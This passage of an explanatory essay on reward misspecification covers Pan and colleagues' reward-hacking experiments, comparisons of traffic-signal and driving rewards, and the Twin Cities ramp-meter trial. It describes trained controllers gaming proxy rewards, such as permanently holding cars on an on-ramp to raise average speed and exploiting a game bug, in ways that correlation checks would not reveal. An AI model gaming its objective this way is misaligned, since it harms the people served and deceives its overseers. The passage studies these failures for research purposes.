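- **Quality of observation.** In the epidemic simulator, with political cost missing from the proxy, they tested a larger random share of the population, which gave the controller a clearer picture of the outbreak. The proxy again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

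In the last two results the proxy did not rise, although it should have if more capability means better optimisation, as is usually assumed. More likely, many policies score about equally on the proxy, and finer control or better data changed which of them training produced. This may be worse for an operator. When hacking raises the proxy, a sudden unexplained improvement can make the operator suspicious, but here the operator would have had no such warning.

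The epidemic result would also look strange to a health ministry, because better testing counts as harmful. This is only because better testing makes it possible to impose restrictions before the public can see a reason for them, and the true reward penalises such restrictions.

### What the larger networks did

On the road with the on-ramp, smaller networks merged the cars they controlled into the traffic and slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp permanently, which raised the average speed but made the average journey much longer, as in the invented example with 21 cars.

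Pan and colleagues call this switch a phase transition. At some threshold of capability, the behaviour changes qualitatively, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops sharply. They found a phase transition in each of the three failing traffic tasks and in the epidemic task without political cost. They define the term in words and mark the transitions on their plots, but give no numerical criterion for how sharp the drop has to be.

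A controller's behaviour can change suddenly even if its ability improves smoothly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller of any size can reach an average speed of 20 m/s by merging well, and that the best speed it can reach by blocking the ramp rises smoothly with its size, from 18 to 23 m/s. Training selects whichever strategy gives the higher average speed. Until blocking reaches 20 m/s, the controller merges and the true reward is steady. Just beyond that point, the controller blocks the ramp and the journey times of the blocked cars rise sharply. Nobody could have predicted this from the true reward of the smaller controllers, which is why Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough for safety.

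It is less clear why blocking should need a large network, since braking and staying put seems easier than merging. Perhaps small networks settle on the first decent strategy they find. The safe networks could be tiny. In their benchmark for detecting aberrant policies, Pan and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of four units as the trusted example for the speed-for-journey-time task. The benchmark also gives an idea of how many policies each threshold is based on. It leaves out policies that were hard to label and contains 23 for that task, seven of them problematic, and 13 for the epidemic task, six of them problematic. That is enough to see a drop, but probably not to tell exactly where it begins or whether it would begin in the same place if the networks were trained again.

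In the epidemic simulator, the larger network tightened restrictions much sooner than the smaller one. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions were high at times when the public could see few signs of infection.

In the insulin simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low glucose, but used more insulin to do it. This is surprising, since too much insulin causes low glucose. Presumably the larger networks timed their doses better. Here the true reward declined without any abrupt change in behaviour.

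In the Atari experiments, some controllers also exploited the simulator. One proxy rewarded keeping the plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Some controllers, however, earned a high proxy reward by using a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running.

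### A positive correlation is no protection

Pan and colleagues found that a simple correlation check would not reliably have exposed the proxies that failed. For each network size, they took one version of the controller from the first 1% of training and another from the point where its proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between proxy reward and true reward across the runs. In most cases it was strongly positive, including in tasks where larger networks lowered the true reward. It was lower late in training than early on, but still high. The exception was the on-ramp task with speed in place of journey time, where the correlation was negative.

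The check had some value, since the most highly correlated pairs of rewards showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. For the pairs in between, a fairly high correlation did little to predict what optimisation would do.

The proxy and the true reward can be strongly correlated across the 30 runs even if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward, because all 30 runs use the same policy and their rewards differ only through chance, such as heavier or lighter traffic. Suppose that under an old policy a busy day scores 10 on both the proxy and the true reward, and a quiet day scores 12 on both. Under a new policy, a busy day scores 20 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, and a quiet day scores 22 and 4. The correlation is perfect within each policy, but switching from the old policy to the new one raises the proxy by 10 and lowers the true reward by 8. An operator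 who measures the true objective on a few days under the current policy learns how the two rewards vary together from day to day, but still doesn't know how they would change under a different policy.

Even the sign of the correlation depends on how one measures it. Laidlaw and colleagues studied the same on-ramp, also substituting speed for journey time, but found a positive correlation when they calculated it over the individual situations that arise under a policy imitating human drivers. When people drive normally, fast traffic and short journeys go together, so a designer familiar with normal traffic would have good reason to choose speed as the proxy.

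### How much rests on the stipulated objective

Since the experimenters wrote the formula for the true reward, how far would the five failures survive a different but reasonable one?

The on-ramp result is the most robust, because probably no road authority wants some cars never to arrive. In a real car, though, the passenger would presumably take the wheel rather than wait indefinitely. The other two traffic failures are also robust, but all three come from a single simulator and two of the three proxies reward speed, so they are not independent evidence.

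The epidemic result is much less robust. The larger network's policy is good if judged only on intensive care and restrictions, and many epidemiologists would recommend acting before hospitals fill up. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the original aim of Kompella and colleagues as minimising economic impact without overwhelming the hospitals. By that standard, the reward that Pan and colleagues treat as a faulty proxy is close to the true objective.

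The size of the assumed political cost matters as well. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which uses the same simulator, lists the proxy's weights as 10 for infections, 0.1 for the stage of restrictions and 0.01 for abrupt changes of stage. In its account, the true reward is the proxy plus a political cost with a weight of 10, the same as infections and a hundred times the weight on restrictions. (The quantities have different scales, so the weights are only a rough guide to importance.) If training succeeds, a controller trained on the proxy scores at least as high on the proxy as the reference policy. Any loss of true reward relative to that policy must then come from the political term, and someone who set that term to zero would see the same controller as an improvement.

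The design is defensible because a real government might omit an unmeasured political cost from its proxy. Simulating that mistake requires inventing a figure for the cost, so the experiment can show what follows if early restrictions have a high political cost, but not whether they do.

The insulin result depends on prices. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment is more expensive only if it uses more than that many extra units for each visit it prevents. They found that it was more expensive, but at half the price of insulin the threshold would be about 8,400 units and the result might change. They have in mind a patient who cannot easily afford treatment and would choose the cheapest option over the safest. Such patients exist, but a doctor comparing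 the two treatments would probably prefer the one that Pan and colleagues count as misaligned.

Laidlaw and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* all use the reversed version of the task, with cost as the proxy for health. A controller trained on cost saves money but harms the patient, whose glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Optimising either quantity harms the other, so both versions of the task produce a failure, and the failure in one does not confirm the failure in the other. Choosing a health measure also takes judgement. The simulator offers several, and *Robust Optimization* uses only one because combining them sensibly would require knowing what clinicians intend.

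### Later studies in the same simulators

These three studies, published between 2024 and 2026, mainly test remedies. For comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained controllers on the proxy alone, and their results include a reference policy, which the 2022 experiments lacked. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss from the proxy ÷ gain from the true reward |
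|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |

The units differ from row to row, so the last column compares two changes within each row. In traffic, training on the proxy reduced true reward, relative to the reference policy, by 41 times as much as training on the true reward increased it. All three results are reward hacking in the strict sense. They are striking because each controller started training as a copy of the reference policy. The traffic controller, for example, drove much like a person before it learned to block the ramp.

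Behaviour in the epidemic simulator seems to have changed between studies. In the 2022 study, the larger networks imposed restrictions early and kept them low on average. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a controller that keeps restrictions high even when infections are low. Few governments would want that, however much weight they give to political cost, so the later result is a more convincing example of failure, although the loss is still counted in the formula as a political cost.

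These experiments don't show how likely hacking is. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their training settings partly to ensure that hacking would occur when no remedy was applied, which is sensible for testing remedies. The epidemic controller also practised on about a million simulated days, or some 2,700 years. No controller could get that much real experience, so one this well optimised would have to be trained in a simulator, where it might also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes, as some of the Atari controllers did.

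Researchers have only partly reproduced the effect of capability, and none of the three studies set out to vary network size. Laidlaw and colleagues used one size per simulator. Their traffic network had four layers of 512 units, or roughly 800,000 parameters, against about 250 for the trusted network of 2022. Hacking at that size is expected from the earlier results, but cannot confirm them without small networks for comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide a little evidence on training time. They corrected the proxies using simulated human preferences, then trained on the corrected versions for longer than usual. The true reward stayed the same or improved in traffic and the epidemic, but eventually got worse in the insulin task, so the correction held there only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

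The training algorithms are hardly newer either. All three studies use proximal policy optimisation, a 2017 method that Pan and colleagues had already used for traffic and the epidemic. The insulin task switched to this method from soft actor-critic, but its objectives were reversed at the same time, so a comparison would reveal little about the algorithm.

The closest thing to a replication of the phase transitions comes from experiments that varied how strongly training penalises departures from the reference policy. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' series in the traffic simulator, doubling the penalty moved the median true reward from about −54,000 to −1,350. The five runs at the stronger setting differed so widely that some must still have been hacking the proxy reward. In the matching insulin series, the true reward improved step by step as the penalty increased tenfold. These results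 agree with the 2022 pattern, abrupt in traffic and gradual for insulin, but weakening the penalty is different from making the controller more capable. A direct test would be to retrain the same traffic controller with networks from four units upwards, several times at each size, and see whether the jump recurs at the same size.

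## Comparisons of reward functions for traffic signals and driving

Engineers who train traffic signals choose proxies they hope are sound, unlike Pan and colleagues, who knew theirs were faulty. Several studies have compared such traffic signal proxies on the same simulated junction with the same learning method. The usual objective is short travel time, but few controllers are trained on it.

### Why travel time is seldom the reward

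A vehicle's travel time is known only when its trip ends. If a ten-minute trip passes eight signals, and each signal's controller makes a decision every five seconds, one travel time has to be used to judge 960 decisions. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*, add that travel time also depends on factors other than the signals, such as a vehicle's speed on an open road, and that a controller often doesn't know a vehicle's destination. Kanis, Samson and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Basics*, note that average travel time is generally not readily available outside a simulator.

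Travel time can still be measured, because navigation apps and GPS-equipped vehicles record whole trips. Wei and colleagues list both as new data sources for signal control. The records arrive too late to score a single signal change, but an operator could use them to check a controller every week.

### The usual substitutes

Most signal controllers are trained on quantities that sensors can measure soon after each decision. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) compared twelve rewards under the limits of real sensors. The table lists the main quantities used.

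| Substitute | Definition | Sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Number of vehicles standing on the approach lanes | Induction loops in the road can be enough |
| Waiting time | Time that those vehicles have stood | Hardware that recognises individual vehicles |
| Delay | Travel time beyond what the trip would take at the speed limit | Speeds of all approaching vehicles, for example from cameras |
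| Average speed | Mean speed near the junction, usually as a share of the limit | The same |
| Throughput | Vehicles that have cleared the junction since the last decision | A counter at the junction |
| Pressure | Queue on the incoming lanes minus queue on the outgoing lanes | Queue sensors on both sides of the junction |

Data from loop detectors is uncertain in practice. Wei and colleagues note that a loop registers a vehicle only as it passes over, and that many junctions have no loops or have poorly maintained ones.

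Definitions of waiting time also vary between studies. Some count a vehicle as waiting when it moves at less than 0.1 m/s, others when its position has not changed. Some measure waiting time from when the vehicle last moved, others from when it entered the road network. If it is measured from the last movement, a car that has stood for 90 seconds and then rolls forward one length starts again from zero, so stop-and-go traffic can have a low waiting time.

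Queue length is the most popular choice. In the survey's table of rewards, 26 studies use it, against ten for waiting time, six for throughput, five for change in delay, three for speed and two for pressure. (Many studies combine several.)

### Why short queues should mean short journeys

Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, give the best argument for queue length. Every second, each standing car adds one to the queue and one second to somebody's wait. Adding up the queue over time therefore gives the total time that all drivers spend waiting. Divide by the number of cars, add the time it takes to drive the approach without stopping, and the result is the average travel time:

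$$\bar T=\frac{\tau\,\bar q}{N}+\frac{l}{\mu}$$

Here $N$ cars pass during a period of length $\tau$, the average queue is $\bar q$, the road has length $l$, and cars travel at speed $\mu$ when traffic flows freely.

The first term comes from Little's law, by which the mean wait equals the mean queue divided by the arrival rate. If 12 cars are queuing on average and 0.2 cars arrive per second, the mean wait is 60 seconds. Driving a 300 m approach at 15 m/s takes another 20 seconds, so the average car needs 80 seconds. The controller cannot change the driving time, so if it cannot change the arrival rate either, it can shorten the average journey only by shortening the average queue.

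This is a much stronger claim than a correlation, because it means total queue length would rank all policies exactly as travel time does. Queue length would then be unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, since reducing it could never increase travel time.

Zheng and colleagues compared reward functions on a simulated junction with steady arrivals of 550 vehicles per lane per hour. A controller trained on queue length alone achieved an average travel time of 31.66 seconds, almost the same as under a classical formula that is optimal for steady traffic. Training on the number of vehicles on the approach, moving or not, gave 33.21 seconds, a mixture of delay and queue length gave 40.02, and delay alone gave 105.57. The result for delay alone is odd, because delay is travel time minus a constant and should in theory do as well as queue length.

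### Where the equivalence breaks

The argument depends on conditions that often fail at real junctions, such as detectors covering the whole queue. Suppose they cover only the first eight cars on each approach, with 30 cars queuing on the main road and 5 on the side road. The controller receives a total of 13 instead of 35. If it then clears the side road while the main queue grows to 50, the measured total falls to 8 even though the real total has risen.

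The arrival rate also has to stay the same whatever the controller does. Suppose long red lights send half the drivers down residential streets, so that arrivals fall from 0.2 to 0.1 cars per second and the average queue shrinks from 12 cars to 8. The mean wait then rises from 60 to 80 seconds, even though the queue is shorter. Neither measure includes the drivers who took other streets.

A queue can also reach back to the previous signal and block cars there even on green. A controller whose reward covers only its own approaches can shorten their queues by releasing cars into a street that is already full, which is a case of scope misspecification. Pressure is meant to prevent this by subtracting the queue on the far side of the junction from the queue waiting to enter it. But Liao, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic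 Signal Control*, object that the difference between two queues does not show how long they are. A movement with 30 cars waiting and 28 on the far side has the same pressure as one with 4 waiting and 2 on the far side. Their version counts only waiting cars close enough to reach the junction before the signal next changes. With a top speed of 10 m/s and a 15-second phase, that means cars within 150 m.

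The formula also treats a car as delayed only when it stands still, so it does not count a line of cars moving at walking pace as a queue. Kanis and colleagues, who use the queue reward, call it only approximately proportional to travel time because the proof neglects changes of speed.

The proof also gives future queues the same weight as present ones, whereas most controllers discount future ones. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.8 per decision, and each 0.6-second extension of a green light counts as one decision. After ten extensions, or six seconds, a queued car counts 11% as much as one queued now.

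Even if all these conditions hold, minimising the average wait per vehicle is not the same as minimising it per person. A bus carrying forty people and a car carrying only its driver each add one vehicle to the queue. Kanis and colleagues suggest giving public transport, lorries or bicycles different weights. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) weights vehicles by mass to discourage stopping heavy ones. A 12,000 kg bus then counts as eight cars, whether full or empty, and a motorcycle counts as about an eighth of a car.

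### Pedestrians as an omitted group

Pedestrians do not add to a vehicle queue, and the table of rewards in the survey by Wei and colleagues has no entry for them. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues simulated a junction with a stage reserved for pedestrians, but they excluded that stage from the controllers' options to keep their results comparable with earlier work. The controllers could choose only between the main road and the side roads, so the reported waiting times are for a junction that never stops all traffic to let people cross.

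If a pedestrian stage had been available and the reward had counted only vehicles, a well-trained controller would almost never have used the stage. This is an instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted-attribute theorem, with green time as the shared resource. Guaranteeing the stage at fixed intervals would prevent the worst outcomes for pedestrians, as a minimum green time does for traffic on a side road.

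Some designers include pedestrians in the reward. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) describes a 2025 method whose reward counts all delayed travellers, whether in private vehicles, on public transport or on foot. It also describes an older reward in which pedestrian waiting time is one of six weighted factors. Both need sensors that can count people, which induction loops cannot do.

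### Twelve rewards at one junction in Greater Manchester

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues simulated a real four-arm junction and calibrated the simulation with three and a half months of flow and journey-time data. The controller received only what the junction's four camera-based sensors could supply, and an emulated signal controller enforced minimum green times and safe transitions. They trained ten controllers for each reward and kept the best. They compared average waiting time per vehicle over 100 simulated half-hours at each of three levels of demand. The middle level is about the observed peak, and the highest is slightly more than the junction can serve.

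| Reward or method | Low demand | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 s | 8.2 s | 14.3 s |
| Average speed | 6.2 s | 8.6 s | 15.0 s |
| Queue length | 6.6 s | 9.0 s | 16.2 s |
| Delay | 6.8 s | 9.2 s | 15.8 s |
| Waiting time | 6.6 s | 11.9 s | 26.3 s |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 s | 16.6 s | 29.2 s |
| Throughput | 28.0 s | 51.2 s | 55.7 s |
| No learning: serve the longest queue | 6.3 s | 9.5 s | 21.3 s |
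| No learning: vehicle-actuated control | 8.7 s | 14.8 s | 27.9 s |

Vehicle-actuated control, a common method in the UK, extends a green light until the detectors have been clear for 1.5 seconds. Compared with this method, at least two of the twelve reward functions made drivers worse off. Rewarding throughput did so at every level of demand, and rewarding change in waiting time did so at medium and high demand.

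At low demand, the better rewards performed about equally well, and simply serving the longest queue worked nearly as well. At high demand, the best reward cut waiting by about half compared with vehicle-actuated control. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that rewarding speed worked better than penalising queue length in heavy traffic because a speed reward also penalises crawling cars. Zheng and colleagues' proof leaves out crawling cars, and here that gap added about two seconds per car.

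The waiting time row is the most surprising, because the controllers were also judged on waiting time. At high demand, controllers trained on it kept drivers waiting almost twice as long as controllers trained on speed did. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues' explanation is that waiting time depends on earlier events, whereas speed and queue length describe the present moment, which suits the learning method better. Their controller received only the last 12 seconds of lane occupancy, so it could not distinguish a car that had stood for 15 seconds from one that had stood for a minute.

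Wei and colleagues say that maximising throughput helps to minimise travel time, especially on congested roads. It performed badly here, possibly because of how the reward was counted. The reward for each decision was the number of cars that had cleared the junction since the previous one. If a busy lane releases a car every two seconds, a 0.6-second extension gives a reward of 0.3 per lane. A change of stage with, say, a seven-second minimum green gives three or four, because the next decision comes much later. A controller that scores per decision would therefore gain by changing the lights constantly, and every change wastes time in which nobody has a green light.

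The figures somewhat overstate how well all the rewards perform, because Cabrejas Egea and colleagues picked the best of ten controllers using the evaluation scores themselves. An operator who trained only one controller would probably get worse results, particularly with a reward whose results vary a lot between runs.

### When training on the outcome itself fails

A controller can do badly on the true objective even when training has found a policy that scores very well on the proxy. It can also do badly because training failed to find a policy that scores well even on the proxy. More training often fixes the second problem but makes the first worse.

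In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) distinguish between informative and expressive rewards. A reward is informative if training on it gets close to the highest value of that reward achieved by any of their controllers, and expressive if it rises as the true objective improves. Their true objective was low carbon dioxide emissions at a simulated junction, under steady traffic and under traffic that peaked above the junction's capacity.

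A controller trained directly on emissions improved only during its first episode and ended with higher emissions than one trained on average speed. The emissions reward was the objective itself, but it gave the controller little information about how to improve.

Schumacher and colleagues measured how consistently reward and emissions moved together during training, on a scale from −1 to 1, where a good reward should score close to −1. The reward for speed scored −0.83 and the reward for queue length −0.36. The reward for gentle braking scored +0.51, so emissions tended to be higher in episodes that earned more reward. They do not explain why. One possibility is that the controller left queues in place, since stationary cars do not brake but still burn fuel.

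This test did better than Pan and colleagues' correlation check, which compared runs of a single policy. Because the policy keeps changing during training, Schumacher and colleagues' figures reflect how emissions differ between policies, which is what a designer needs to know. But someone has to measure the true objective for each policy, which is easy only in a simulator.

Mundane and colleagues found another reward that failed when judged by the quantity it measured. They trained controllers at a simulated two-phase junction, three times with each of four rewards.

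| Reward | Waiting time | Average queue | Vehicles served | Travel time | CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 320.1 s | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 s | 28.4 kg |
| Queue length | 9.3 s | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 s | 16.8 kg |
| Change in waiting time | 4.4 s | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 s | 16.2 kg |
| Average speed | 16.7 s | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 s | 14.3 kg |

The controller trained to minimise waiting time produced by far the most waiting. It also has the shortest average travel time in the table, so an operator who looked only at that column would choose it.

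By Little's law, the average travel time of 22.6 seconds is too low to include every car. An average queue of 79.8 cars over a 1,000-second episode adds up to 79,800 seconds of waiting, or 120 seconds per car even if shared among 664 cars, the most that any controller served. The travel-time figure most likely covers only cars that completed their trip. A controller that nearly always gave green to one road would produce this pattern, because cars on that road would finish quickly and the rest would be left out of the average, much like the car held on the on-ramp. Travel time is the true objective in most of this research, but it is a bad measure if it excludes people who never arrive.

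Excluding the waiting-time reward, whose figure of 22.6 seconds is misleading, the speed reward gave the shortest travel time and the lowest emissions, but longer waits than queue length or change in waiting time. In a second experiment with buses, lorries and motorcycles, the weighted version again had the lowest average emissions of the six methods, at 12.5 kg against 12.8 kg for change in waiting time, but this difference is not meaningful because the standard deviations were more than 5 kg.

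Speed has the best record as a reward in these comparisons, but no ranking of rewards holds across the studies. Change in waiting time was among the worst rewards in Manchester but among the best in the study by Mundane and colleagues. Delay performed very badly in the study by Zheng and colleagues but fairly well in Manchester. All four studies used versions of deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action, so the method may partly explain even the failures they share.

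### Weights chosen by hand

Many designers combine several quantities into one reward and must decide how much weight to give each. Wei and colleagues say that there is no principled way to choose the weights yet, and that small differences in them can change the results dramatically.

Schumacher and colleagues combined reward terms in pairs and varied their weights in nine steps. An equal mixture of queue length and braking gave the lowest emissions in both kinds of traffic, although neither term worked well alone. A mixture of queue length and speed worked only when the weight on queue length was at or near zero. Shorter queues and higher speeds are both desirable, so a designer would have had no reason to expect this second mixture to perform badly.

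Details of the formula can matter as much as the weights. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) uses a reward with weights of 0.7 on waiting time, 0.2 on speed and 0.1 on fuel. It first divides each quantity by a typical maximum and caps the result at 1. The paper's text gives the maximum for fuel as 50 mL, but the formula divides by 100, which halves the effective weight on fuel below the cap. Waiting beyond the cap of 200 seconds does not lower the reward further, so the reward is least sensitive to waiting time when congestion is worst.

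Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) use thresholds instead, in a simulated district with 25 junctions. A queue of fewer than 10 vehicles incurs no penalty, a moderate queue incurs one point per vehicle, and a queue of 25 or more incurs ten points per vehicle. One street with 25 queuing cars is therefore penalised 250 points, while ten streets with 24 each are penalised 240 in total, so the reward is higher in the second case even though 240 cars are queuing rather than 25. A steeper penalty for long queues can be justified because they block other junctions, but the reward then no longer tracks total queue length, which is linked to travel time. Li and colleagues also tried a second reward that included travel time, which reduced average travel time to 63% of that under fixed signal timings. They report no travel time for the first reward, so their results don't show whether adding travel time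 helped.

### How designers write rewards for driving

Research on self-driving cars has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) applied eight simple checks to reward functions from papers in leading venues and found flaws in nearly all of them. Several of the checks require only arithmetic, not a simulator. One compares how the reward function ranks a crash, a parked car and a successful trip with how people would rank them. Another calculates how many crashes would be acceptable under the reward function.

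In an invented example, a successful 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns nothing and a crash loses 50. These values rank the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, more than a car that stays parked. The two score equally only when the car crashes on one trip in six, or about once every 60 km. Nobody would accept a car that crashed that often, and the designer could have found the problem in a minute. Other checks cover missing attributes, loopholes that a controller could learn, and signs that the designers arrived at the reward by trial and error.

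In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the common practice of writing a reward, training a controller, looking at the result and adjusting the reward. Their computational experiments showed that a reward tuned this way can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with another. They then observed experts designing rewards and found the same overfitting. The experts also tended to judge each situation and action on its own, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time. A signal designer might give a point whenever a stopped car sets off again, because that is good in itself, but a controller could then collect more points by stopping more cars.

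### From the simulator to the street

All six signal studies whose results are described here ran in simulators. Only Cabrejas Egea and colleagues say that their work was later used to manage real traffic, and they give no results from that use. When the others mention real-world data, they mean recorded traffic replayed in software.

Researchers who replay recorded traffic can at least test a controller on traffic it was not trained on, though few seem to do so. Schumacher and colleagues cite a survey in which only seven of 21 studies evaluated their controllers under distinct traffic scenarios. Experiments by Kanis and colleagues, using two hours of traffic from each of five junctions in Hangzhou, suggest what the other 14 may have missed. They retrained Zheng and colleagues' controller, with its queue reward, on four of the junctions. At the fifth, average travel time was 96 seconds in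 one hour and 842 seconds in the other. With the same reward, but with separate counts of waiting and approaching vehicles and the distance of the approaching ones as input, the averages were 85 and 107 seconds. Each result comes from a single training run. The reward did not cause the 842-second average, and comparing rewards would not have revealed what did.

Replayed traffic also does not react to the signal, because each car appears at its recorded time and follows its recorded route however long it has to wait. Such a simulation therefore cannot test the condition that the controller does not affect arrivals, or show whether a policy would divert drivers onto residential streets.

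## Field trials that measured the final outcome

Only a trial on a real road or in a real hospital can show how real drivers respond to a controller or whether a treatment keeps patients alive. Few operators pay for one. This section covers two road trials and two medical trials. One road trial tested a learning system, and the other tested a fixed ramp-metering algorithm. The medical trials each tested a treatment protocol that clinicians carried out. All four controllers targeted a measurable proxy for what their operators wanted.

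### Switching off the ramp meters in the Twin Cities

A ramp meter is a traffic light on a freeway on-ramp that lets cars through one or two at a time. It breaks up groups of cars that would otherwise merge together and holds traffic back when the freeway is nearly full. By 2000 the Minnesota Department of Transportation had about 430 meters on 210 miles of freeway around Minneapolis and St Paul. The meters' algorithm was designed to keep the freeway flowing and had no firm limit on how long a driver might wait on the ramp.

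Some drivers doubted that the meters helped, and state senator Dick Day campaigned against them. In its 2000 session, the legislature ordered the department to switch the meters off and study the effect. The study cost $651,600. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) gives the results.

The consultants collected data for five weeks with the meters running, from 11 September to 15 October. The department then turned off every meter in the region from 16 October to 8 December. The consultants skipped the first week of the shutdown to let drivers adjust, then collected another five weeks of data. They concentrated on four freeway corridors and some parallel main roads, and surveyed 1,500 people by telephone. Cameras, incident response and electronic message signs kept working during the shutdown, so the comparison isolates the effect of the meters from that of the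 rest of the traffic management system.

Comparing the two periods does not separate the effect of the meters from that of the season. Metered freeways had 261 peak-period crashes in the first period, with the meters on, and 476 in the second, with them off, an increase of 82%. But crashes rise every autumn as the days shorten and the weather worsens. Using records from earlier years, the consultants estimated that the second period would have had 377 crashes even with the meters on. The actual count was 26% above that estimate, so more than half of the original increase was probably seasonal.

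The correction assumes that autumn 2000 resembled earlier autumns. If unusually bad weather had added another 10% to the expected number of crashes, the increase due to the shutdown would have been 15%. The types of crash support the view that the meters prevented some crashes. Side-swipes tripled while rear-end crashes rose by only 15%, which makes sense if the missing meters made merging harder.

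The meters improved traffic on the freeway. Without them, peak throughput in vehicle miles fell by 14%, and speeds fell by about 7 mph over the whole peak period and 18 mph in the busiest hour. A nine-mile drive that took about 12 minutes with metering took 2.5 minutes longer without it, an increase of 22%. But with the meters on, drivers waited an average of 2.3 minutes on the ramp, so a driver who waited that long and then drove nine miles saved only 12 seconds overall.

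This is the on-ramp problem in real traffic. Measured by freeway speed alone, the meters appeared to save 2.5 minutes per trip, but extra time on the ramp cancelled nearly all of that saving. Unlike the simulated cars that blocked the ramp permanently, the meters did not make the average journey longer.

The consultants scaled up the results from the four corridors to the whole region and put a price on each effect.

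| | Effect of metering per year | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 25,121 hours saved | $0.2 million |
| Unexpected delay | 2,583,620 hours avoided | $25.4 million |
| Crashes | 1,041 avoided | $18.2 million |
| Emissions | 1,161 tons avoided | $4.1 million |
| Fuel | 5.5 million gallons more used | −$8.0 million |
| Total | | $40.0 million |

The saving in travel time is about 100 hours per working day across the region. Shared among 360,000 drivers, that would be one second each. The case for metering therefore depends on predictability and safety. Without those two benefits, the meters would have cost the public $3.6 million a year, not counting the cost of running them. The crash savings alone outweigh that loss, even after including the metering system's cost of $2.6 million a year.

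The largest item, unexpected delay, is also the least certain. Over nine miles, metering made freeway travel time more predictable by 1.9 minutes but made the wait on the ramp less predictable by about 1.85 minutes. The net gain is smaller than the 12 seconds saved in average travel time, yet the annual total for unexpected delay is a hundred times the total for average travel time. About 46% of peak travellers in the corridors did not normally meet a working meter, so they got the benefit on the freeway without the wait, but that applies to average travel time as well. The totals must depend heavily on how the consultants weighted and extrapolated the corridor data.

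The consultants calculated fuel use from average speeds rather than measuring it. Cars burn less fuel at the lower speeds that followed the shutdown, so the calculation showed that metering increased fuel use. It left out the extra braking and accelerating in congested traffic, and Cambridge Systematics acknowledge that including these would have reduced or offset the increase. Four other areas that evaluated the fuel effects of metering reported savings of about 6% to 13%. It is therefore unclear whether metering raised or lowered fuel use in the Twin Cities.

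Freeway traffic fell by an average of 9% during the shutdown, but traffic on the parallel main roads did not change significantly. The consultants thought that the missing drivers had probably travelled earlier or later, or used local streets where nobody counted traffic. The table also omits any harm to those drivers or to the residents of those streets.

### Who gained from metering, and what changed afterwards

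In *Ramp Meters on Trial* (2006), David Levinson and Lei Zhang analysed afternoon traffic on several of the freeways, with the meters on and off. They found that metering favoured long trips over short ones, and that some short trips took longer with the meters on. The consultants' averages show why. Metering saved 2.5 minutes over nine miles but added a 2.3-minute wait, so if the saving is spread evenly, a driver has to travel about 8.3 miles to break even. A three-mile trip takes about a minute and a half longer, and a twenty-mile trip is more than three minutes shorter. Drivers who join the freeway beyond the metered area gain the most because they don't wait at a meter.

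The surveys showed a similar split. Drivers on the I-494 corridor thought their trips had become longer during the shutdown, while those on I-35W thought theirs had become shorter. Drivers also overestimated their waits, reporting five or six minutes on most corridors, about twice the measured average for the peak period.

Public support for keeping the meters off stayed at about 20% during the shutdown, while support for modifying the system rose from about 60% to 70%. Soon after the trial, the department shortened the meters' operating hours, made the lights change to green sooner and left several meters on flashing yellow. It later introduced a new algorithm that limited waits to four minutes on ordinary ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways. When the estimated wait approached the limit, the meter had to release cars faster, even if the freeway was crowded.

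A limit of this kind protects a quantity that the old objective omitted, much as a minimum green time protects a side road. In simulations, University of Minnesota researchers found that the new algorithm shortened ramp queues but lost some of the old algorithm's benefit on the freeway. The department could justify that trade because the shutdown had shown that the longer waits saved little total travel time.

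### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

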